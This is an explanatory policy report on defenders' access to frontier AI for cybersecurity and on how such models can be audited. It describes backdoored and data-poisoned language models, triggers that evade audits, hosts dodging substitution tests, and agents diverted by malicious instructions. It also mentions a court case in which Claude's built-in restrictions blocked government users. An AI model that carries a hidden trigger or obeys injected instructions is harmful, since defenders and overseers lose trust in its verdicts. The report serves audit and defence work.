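The United States rejected Britain's request for an exemption from the order, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not learn from the episode and diversify. Leaders at that week's G7 summit discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models.

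The European Union had particular reason to be annoyed. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, earlier that month. In July, the European Commission published an action plan that includes more structured ways to obtain secure access to advanced models.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, even if it was misguided or disproportionate. This is probably right, since the stated concern was a flaw in Fable's safeguards and the government did not single out Europe. But a defender in Lyon loses the model whatever Washington's motive, and Britain's request was refused, so even a close alliance was not enough to restore access.

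The direct harm to defence was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and those that did could go back to an older Claude model. A similar order two years from now could do much more damage, because a hospital might have built its night-time monitoring around a single model.

Signing up with two suppliers would only partly solve this. A second American supplier protects a customer against the failure of one company, but both have to obey the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government also asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model initially to vetted partners.

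Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to other countries in a crisis, which was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite being a US ally for decades. They advise governments to list the loss of AI access in their national risk registers and to negotiate guarantees with other governments, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. They think almost no country can train models that rival the leading ones, and that running existing models on machines the country controls is more realistic.

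### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model is the most direct protection against a cut-off, because its developer cannot withdraw a copy the defender already has. The degree of protection also depends on whose machines run the model.

| Arrangement | Who can cut the defender off | Who could see the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | The developer, its government or a cloud supplier | The developer and sometimes a cloud company | A fee for each use |
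| Open-weight model on rented machines | The cloud company or its government | The cloud company | Rent and technical staff |
| Open-weight model on the defender's machines | Nobody outside, unless an intruder reaches the machines | The defender | Hardware and technical staff |

The largest models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. The compressed weights would still need 18 data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus memory for the text the model is reading. Such cards typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

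Open-weight models are much cheaper to use in AISI's figures, but a defender that runs one on its own machines may not save as much. A long attempt at one of AISI's test networks, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the prices that the developers charge for hosting their own models. A busy hosting service shares its hardware among many customers, while a defender with its own machines pays for them even when they are idle.

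If the hardware costs $600,000 and lasts four years, it costs $150,000 a year before electricity and staff. That would pay for about 1,765 of the $85 attempts on a hosted model, or almost five a day. A large bank might make that many attempts, but a hospital that investigates a serious incident once a year would not, so it would be better off with a smaller model, rented machines or a system shared with other hospitals. If an attacker hits all the hospitals sharing a system at once, however, they will have to compete for the same machines.

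*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, argues that a cheap model that produces more false findings can cost more overall, because people have to examine each one. It suggests using open-weight models for narrower jobs, such as a first pass through the data, summaries, or the analysis of private code that can't be sent outside the organization. A defender could then remove passwords and personal data from the difficult questions and send them to a hosted model.

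The gap in ability has shrunk quickly, at least for attacks. In July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's first simulated corporate network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best models were able to run code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In December, AISI reported that Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed comparably to Mythos 5.

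For a defender outside Project Glasswing, the strongest model usable on malware may be an open-weight one that is several months behind the best restricted model. Mythos 5 was never available to most organisations, and Fable's classifiers block much of the security work that Mythos will do. However, AISI measured skill at attacking, which doesn't guarantee good judgement about containment. In the tests of AI defenders, a small local model locked itself out of its own machine.

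Keeping the data in-house is a clearer advantage. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends keeping a local or open-weight option partly for this reason. It also advises defenders who plan to use a hosted model to test that model on real malicious files before an incident. Harmless samples may not trigger the safeguards, and the team would then discover the refusals during an attack, as Hugging Face did.

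A local model needs at least as much preparation. The defender should download the weights in advance, because hosting platforms can remove a model. It should also record a fingerprint of the files to detect later changes, since Hugging Face, where many people get their weights, was itself attacked in July. The model should run on a separate network with its own accounts. Otherwise, an intruder with administrator rights could switch it off or read the investigation. Staff should practise with as many logs as a real attack would produce, because a machine that can process an ordinary day's logs may take far too long with that many.

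A defender that runs its own model also has to maintain it. The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can make the users of an open-weight model install an update. The defender may also inherit faults that ordinary tests don't reveal.

Governments could also restrict this option. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models at home. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if the United States persuaded its allies to do the same, their main supply of models and their fallback would both depend on Washington. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Defenders' existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind attackers'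 tools each month.

### The same models in attackers' hands

The main objection to open-weight models is that attackers can run them too. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the official tests, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

This argument is about whether developers should publish such models, and it is much weaker as an argument against using one that is already public. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.2 gives attackers nothing they didn't have, and refusing to use it on principle only makes the hospital's own investigation harder. Attackers also need hardware to run large models, although they can use stolen cloud accounts.

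Safeguards on hosted models are still useful, even though attackers can use open-weight models while defenders put up with refusals. The best hosted models are usually some months ahead of open-weight ones, and removing their safeguards would give attackers that lead as well. Safeguards also make attackers break up their requests or invent cover stories, which takes time and gives the developer more chances to notice them. An attacker who stays on a hosted service also leaves records that can help victims.

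Whether restrictions help overall depends on how long they delay attackers and defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that the gap of four to seven months between comparable closed and open-weight models doesn't show how long either delay lasts. A skilled attacker can look for a substitute through any channel, legal or not, but a defender needs one it can afford, install and lawfully use, which may take longer.

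Suppose restricting a model prevents $10 million of damage for every month it delays attackers, and costs $5 million in lost protection for every month it delays defenders. If attackers need four months to find a substitute and defenders need six, the restriction saves $40 million and costs $30 million. If attackers need only two months, it saves $20 million, which is less than it costs. But if vetted access gets the model to defenders in one month, the cost falls to $5 million, and the restriction is worthwhile even against the faster attackers.

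Nobody has good estimates of these delays, and vetting will never reach every defender. But the example suggests that developers should keep the safeguards and work harder to admit defenders quickly, especially small organisations and those outside the United States. In the meantime, defenders with the resources should apply for vetted access and keep a tested open-weight model ready in case the hosted one refuses a request or becomes unavailable.

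## What an audit of a defensive model can show

Testing a model before an attack helps only if the same model is in use during the attack and the tests would have exposed its important faults. Before letting a model isolate the bank's machines, a bank needs to know whether it is the model that the testers examined, whether it has changed since, whether it overlooks certain attackers, whether it leaks data, and whether its developer could alter it during a crisis. How well an auditor can answer these questions depends mainly on what the auditor can see.

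### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights, so the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and results of the developer's own tests, ideally with staff who can explain them. There are also levels between black-box and white-box access, such as when a service shows the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote.

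| Question | Queries alone | Weights | Training records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the tested model? | Large differences from a trusted copy | An exact match, if the defender holds the files | Which version the developer serves to which customers |
| Has it changed? | Shifts in its answers to the same prompts | Any change to the files | What the developer changed, and why |
| Does it overlook certain attackers? | Common faults, and rare ones the auditor thinks to test | Faults that are hard to find by guessing prompts | Suspicious training data and failures the developer already knows about |
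| Does it leak data? | Whether an outsider can trick it into revealing secrets | What it has memorised from training | Who can read customers' prompts, and how long the developer keeps them |
| Can its developer alter it? | Almost nothing | Whether the defender's own copy is still the same | How the developer approves and installs updates |

Casper and colleagues' main objection to black-box audits is that a limited number of queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule out faults without further assumptions. The auditor also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A hosted model may seem to ignore hidden instructions in a malicious file only because a filter removed them first, and the same model could fail on a platform without that filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

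*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for every audit. Queries show how the real system behaves, work on any type of model and are less likely to leak the developer's secrets. This is a good argument for testing the finished product, since a hospital will use the model together with its filters, but the objection about rare faults still stands. Queries may be enough for auditing a model that only moves alerts up a queue, but a model with administrator passwords should be examined more closely.

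Developers have legitimate reasons to protect their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests on the developer's machines without copying anything, or bringing the auditors to a secure site, as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would add some protection.

### Is it the model that was tested?

A company that hosts a model can save money by secretly replacing it with a smaller one or with a compressed copy that needs less memory. It might also send requests to another model when its machines are busy. This could harm defenders during an attack on many organisations at once, which would produce an unusual number of requests.

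Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models gave correct details of their size or compression less than 5% of the time. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made another model give a false name. Ordinary benchmarks are too coarse to tell similar models apart. One version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.

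A better method is to compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues tested a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token.

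Suppose an auditor shows a log to the trusted copy 100 times and to the service 100 times, and asks each time whether the log records an attack. Each answer is one word, so two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "yes" 80 times and the service 60 times. Two answers drawn at random from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for two answers from the service, and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for one answer from each. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

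Chance alone would produce some difference even between two identical models. To allow for this, the auditor mixes all 200 answers, deals them into two random groups of 100 and calculates MMD² again. In 1,000 such shuffles, only about three would give a value of 0.08 or more, which is strong evidence that the service is answering differently.

Suppose the service uses the substitute for only one request in five. It would answer "yes" about 76 times, and MMD² would fall to 0.0032, because replacing a share *ρ* of the answers multiplies MMD² by *ρ*², which is 1/25 here. About 60% of shuffles would produce a difference at least that large, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect a substitution. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,700 answers from each source, compared with roughly 80 if the service used the substitute for every request.

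Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They set the test to wrongly flag an honest service 5% of the time. When a service replaced 20% of a large Llama model's answers with those of a compressed copy, the test flagged it about as rarely as it would an honest service. With smaller models, the test usually missed the substitution even when every answer came from the compressed copy.

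The test can also wrongly flag an honest service. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that hosts choose how much randomness to allow, which unlikely words to exclude and what standing instructions to add, usually without documenting these choices. Any of them can change the answers. API-TAIL therefore tries to distinguish the effects of legitimate settings from those of a different model. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how likely it would have been to write the text the service returned.

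Both methods need a trusted copy, so they suit open-weight models on rented machines. A bank can't check Claude or GPT this way unless the developer provides a reference. It can still save the model's answers to a set of prompts, then rerun the prompts every week and compare the answers. A large difference would mean that something had changed, but it might be only a setting. The bank would have to ask the developer what it was.

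The choice of prompts matters because a dishonest host may recognise an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that such a host could send unusual queries to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A security team can make its audit harder to recognise by using its own old alerts as prompts, since they look just like its everyday queries.

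Some processors can provide stronger evidence because they have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can produce a signed statement of which software and model it is running. In Cai and colleagues' test, using this environment reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests arrived together and by about 15% for a single request. The host has to offer the service, someone has to publish the correct fingerprint for the model, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement then shows that the model is the one the testers examined, which may still have faults.

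A defender that runs its own model can compare the fingerprint of its files with that of the tested files. A match rules out a change to even a single weight, so confirming that the model in use is the one that was tested is the only part of an audit where an open-weight model has an almost complete advantage.

### How many tests a rare fault needs

Suppose a model overlooks an attack in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* random tests all miss this fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least once, the auditor needs to reduce that chance to 5%:

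(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

An auditor needs about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100 prompts, and about three million for one that appears once in a million. If 3,000 random tests reveal no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000.

Three million prompts at one cent each would cost $30,000, which a large company could afford. Recognising the fault is harder, because the auditor needs to know the right answer to every prompt. If the auditor detects only half of the wrong answers, the audit needs six million prompts.

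In the earlier example of a company whose filter passes about 11,000 alerts a day to a language model, a fault with a rate of one in a million would appear about once in three months, and most of the affected alerts would be false alarms. But an attacker who knows what causes the fault can produce it on every attempt. The 3/*p* rule assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive, and an attacker has every reason to choose different ones.

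An auditor worried about particular attackers should therefore test for them directly, for example by taking the records of a real intrusion and changing only the language of the comments, the country of the network address or the name of the malware. If the model's verdict changes, the auditor has found a fault that might never have appeared in random tests.

Some models behave very differently in different languages. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-only audit would have missed this. The difference is a good reason to test a defensive model in every language likely to appear in its logs, though censored answers don't imply that the model overlooks Chinese hackers.

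### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input that makes a model behave in a way that someone planted. For example, a defensive model might analyse intrusions correctly but report that nothing is wrong whenever the log contains a certain string of letters. An attacker who knew the string could include it in a file name.

If the trigger were eight random lower-case letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities. With one random string per prompt, the 3/*p* rule gives more than 600 billion tests. An auditor could put thousands of strings in each prompt, but that would help only if the trigger still worked when surrounded by other strings. The auditor also wouldn't know to try eight letters, because the trigger could be a date, an unusual combination of commands or a style of writing.

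The developer, a dishonest employee or an intruder could plant a trigger in the model. An outsider might do it by publishing poisoned text that the developer later collects for training. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The attack took about the same number of documents for the largest model as for the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text. This trigger only made the models write gibberish. Teaching a much larger model to overlook one attacker while otherwise behaving normally would probably be harder.

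*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, in some circumstances, no practical test could find a trigger. One of its constructions uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. To find the trigger by sending queries, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound. This construction works for any machine learning model, but someone who can inspect the model's workings might notice the part that checks signatures.

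The paper's other construction hides a trigger even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The proof covers certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, and relies on cryptographic assumptions. It shows that an auditor with access to the weights can still miss a trigger, but not that anyone can hide one this well in GLM-5.2, because today's large language models learn differently.

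Cruder triggers may be much easier to detect. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. However, a follow-up study found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. Given one such case and one ordinary case, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

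That is an excellent score, but the researchers had planted the triggers and had examples of the bad behaviour to test against. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has a trigger. The classifier also has to be running when the trigger is present, so it would be more useful as a permanent monitor than in a single inspection.

A defender may not know whose weights it is using. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that other people had derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. If a trigger survived the adaptation, it could reach customers who had never heard of the original model. An audit should therefore trace a model's origins as well as test its behaviour.

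### Looking inside the model

Instead of guessing at prompts, an auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to push the model towards a wrong answer, make them, and repeat. Casper and colleagues report that this often finds strings of apparent nonsense that a person would never think of trying. Some strings that researchers found with open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so an auditor without the weights can try attacks developed on other models. But if such an attack fails, the auditor learns little about the closed model.

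The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities reappear. This helps check a developer's claim to have removed an ability, since a small number of examples can undo much of a model's safety training. An auditor could test a suspected blind spot in a defensive model the same way. If the model learns to recognise a type of attack after very few examples, it may already have had most of the relevant knowledge.

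Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model's internal activity means. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political opinions. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a list of conversations in which the model happened not to adjust them.

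The same method could help show whether a defensive model treats attackers from different countries differently, but a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a model that reads a log full of Russian text will almost certainly represent the text as Russian. The auditor would still have to test whether this affects the verdict, for example by changing that part of the model's internal activity and checking whether the verdict changes.

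A complete explanation of a model would let an auditor draw much stronger conclusions, because the auditor could predict how the model would respond to whole classes of input. Researchers have studied in detail how some networks perform simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that doing the same for larger systems was still an open challenge.

Even a partial explanation can point the auditor towards suspicious behaviour that ordinary tests can then confirm. It would be unwise to give a model more authority just because an interpretability tool found nothing wrong.

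### Evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and defenders elsewhere worry that these models might contain triggers or favour Chinese hackers. Official tests have found faults in some of them, but not the ones people fear most.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the model that Hugging Face used after hosted models refused to help. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. This is fairly encouraging for a defender, because weak safeguards mainly make a model more useful to criminals. Poor resistance to hidden instructions would be a much bigger problem for the defender.

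CAISI had found that problem in an earlier group of models. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes CAISI's 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. An AI defender regularly reads text written by attackers, so this would be a good reason to avoid R1-0528. The result isn't evidence about the models that DeepSeek and its competitors have released since.

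Independent tests can also check how capable a model is. In 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report had suggested. This could be because private questions are harder for a developer to prepare for, but a different choice of tasks could also explain the lower results, so they don't prove that DeepSeek exaggerated.

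CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to succeed, and it compared the DeepSeek models as part of a national plan for AI. But CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has found problems too. In July 2025 it tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the company now called Z.ai, and rated nine medium risk, three low risk and one controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI also notes that the tests identified some high risks but that most of the published results are anonymised. The results therefore give a defender reason to test such models but don't identify which one to avoid.

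These results don't show that a developer planted a trigger for the Chinese state, but they don't rule it out either, because ordinary tests would not include a well-designed trigger. The same is true of American models, so the suspicion about Chinese ones rests on who might want to plant a trigger and who could make a company do it. A defence ministry that expects attacks from China might reasonably refuse to let a Chinese model dismiss alerts, but it should treat this as a precaution rather than a response to a known fault.

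A local hospital, by contrast, is more likely to face criminals, who would need to know about a trigger to use it. But a model that readily follows hidden instructions would expose the hospital to any attacker who can write a convincing file. So the hospital should probably give more weight to how well a model resists prompt injection in tests than to its country of origin.

### Where the data goes

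An auditor can test for some leaks by planting a unique fake password in a log. If the password later appears in an answer to someone else or in a request to an outside address, it has leaked. The test should include hidden instructions telling the model to send the password out, because an attacker would try that.

An auditor needs access to the host's documents, systems and staff to find out whether the host keeps the password in its records and which employees can read it, because querying the model can't show this. A trusted execution environment with the right settings can hide customers' prompts from the host, but it would also prevent the monitoring for which Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data.

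A local open-weight model is easier to check. The weights are numbers, so they can't open a network connection, but the software that runs the model might, and so might the model if it has the right tools. The defender can block outgoing traffic and watch for attempts to get around the block, even if nobody understands the model's internal activity. This doesn't protect data that people deliberately copy out, such as a report in which the model has quoted a working password.

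### When a developer's influence counts as a security risk

On 25 September 2026, a US appeals court accepted that a developer's ability to shape its own model can make the model a national-security risk. The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

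The Pentagon was concerned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The Pentagon could also test each model before deploying it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely accepted this in a parallel case. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to Claude once it is running in a national-security system. The government's version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interfere with the model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, the court ruled that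 the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a separate designation under a broader law from 2018. The law defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The court held, by two votes to one, that this covered Anthropic. It noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

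The court's answer on the kill switch is the most important part of the ruling for other defenders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic influences Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant.

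Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's replacement with the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers.

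The majority's point about new versions is sound as a description of how models work. A defender has to update its model to keep up with attackers, and each update brings whatever the developer has changed. But every developer has this influence, so the point applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic differed from them in refusing the Pentagon's terms. Neither court found that the company had sabotaged Claude.

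The ruling is not final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation remains in force until the court acts.

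A defender can reduce the same risk without a court by controlling when it updates. If it hosts the model on its own machines, or has a contract that fixes the version, it can run the new version beside the old one on the same alerts, examine every case where their verdicts differ, and keep the old version until it is satisfied with the new one. This would catch an update that made the model refuse an important task, but probably not a trigger, since both versions would behave normally until somebody used it.

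## How a state could build its own audit capacity

A well-run bank can compare two versions of a model on its old alerts, but it can't find out how the developer trained them, and most hospitals couldn't do either. A state could do this work once for every organisation that uses the model. To do it without the developer's consent, the state would need skilled staff, computing power, realistic test networks, a secure way to examine closed models, a legal right to demand access and records, and authority to investigate incidents. Money can buy the first three, and Britain has spent heavily on them, but it still lost early access to the newest American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 because the White House asked the developers to withhold them.

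### Staff, computers and test networks

Skilled people are the hardest of the three to get quickly. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls technical staff AISI's most critical asset. The institute has recruited well even though it pays less than private companies. Smaller countries have far less to spend. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) puts AISI's yearly budget at £66 million (A$132 million). Canada's institute has C$10 million (A$11 million) and Australia's has A$7.5 million. If an evaluator costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, 30 evaluators would use Australia's whole budget, leaving nothing for computers.

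A small institute could borrow people from the country's signals intelligence agency. Merchant points out that Australia is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years on its agency's cyber programme, REDSPICE, whose staff need much the same skills as people who test models for hacking ability. Some of these staff work at lower levels of secrecy, so they can cooperate with outsiders more easily. But an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep a model's flaws to itself, so the institute should settle beforehand who decides whether to warn hospitals.

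A state would need to spend little on computing to test a hosted model. By AISI's figures, one long attempt on a test network costs $85, so ten attempts by each of five models on each of three networks would cost $12,750. Examining a model's weights is more expensive. The uncompressed weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 70 data-centre graphics cards, which would cost $2.1 million at $30,000 each. Analysing what a model did can also be expensive. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of a model's time to analyse OpenAI's records of the July intrusion. A small institute might therefore be able to afford the tests but still struggle to investigate an incident.

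AISI's software for running tests, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes already use it. The test networks are harder to share, because a developer could train its model on any that became public. They also go out of date. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that undefended networks are becoming too easy for the best models, so evaluators need hardened ones with active monitoring, which take more work to build and run. A country also needs some networks of its own, because a model that protects a simulated British company may do worse in a Portuguese hospital with old scanners and Portuguese file names in its logs.

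Private companies could do some of this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI set requirements for "sovereign assurance", meaning domestic firms that can evaluate the models used in critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service would certify the firms, and government departments would hire them. Britain is unusually well placed to do this because its AI assurance industry already provides 12,500 jobs. The plan would ease the staff shortage, but a firm that also works for developers has a reason to audit them leniently. The government could reduce this problem by choosing and paying the auditor itself.

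### Where access rests on consent

AISI grew out of personal contact with the companies it tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers have since let AISI test models before release, but no law requires them to.

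This worked well for three years, and AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had examined both Mythos and Fable before Anthropic released them, access that few others had. Early access let AISI form its own view of Fable 5, though it did not prevent the trouble over that model, whose safeguards Amazon's researchers got around almost immediately.

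The US Office of the National Cyber Director then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to certain American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

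The White House reversed its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it came just as a new model reached American defenders, and AISI could not end it.

A parliamentary committee now wants Britain to have statutory powers for model access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists the lack of these powers among ten gaps in British law. Other gaps include the lack of independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous model. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful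 models in its 2024 manifesto.

Such a law could have helped in September, when the obstacle was the American government. The White House had only made a request, and a legal duty to let AISI test the model would have given Anthropic a good reason to refuse. It would also have made the request more awkward to make. But a British statute could not have overridden a formal export control like the June directive, and a company that obeyed the British law might have got into trouble with the American government.

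The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and can't force a company to hand over a model. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, much less than AISI now receives. Merchant notes that the US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to work with developers and national security agencies to test leading models for cyber, chemical and biological risks.

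Developers have stronger reasons to cooperate with CAISI than with AISI, because CAISI is part of the US government, which can block their exports and is a major customer. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models. On 9 October, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. CAISI can therefore get most of what it needs without powers of its own, but another country could not copy this arrangement unless the main developers were based there.

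### Where access rests on law

The European Union has the clearest legal right to examine a general-purpose model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model to check the developer's compliance with the Act. The office can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate risks to the whole Union. The Commission may request access through the model's ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

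The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The power to fine these developers took effect in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use it.

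| Institution | Published resources | Basis of its access | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Agreements with developers | None |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Agreements, with pressure from the rest of the government | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | The AI Act | A fine, or removal from the European market |
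| Canada's institute | C$10 million a year | Agreements | None |
| Australia's institute | A$7.5 million a year | Agreements | None |

The EU's powers apply only to models on the European market, so they probably don't reach a model that its developer offers only to American organisations or uses only in its own laboratory. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and a developer could dispute whether "technical means" includes a full copy. Only the Commission can use these powers, so a French ministry worried about a hospital's AI defender would have to persuade it to act. The Act also doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, as Csernatoni and Pawlak stress.

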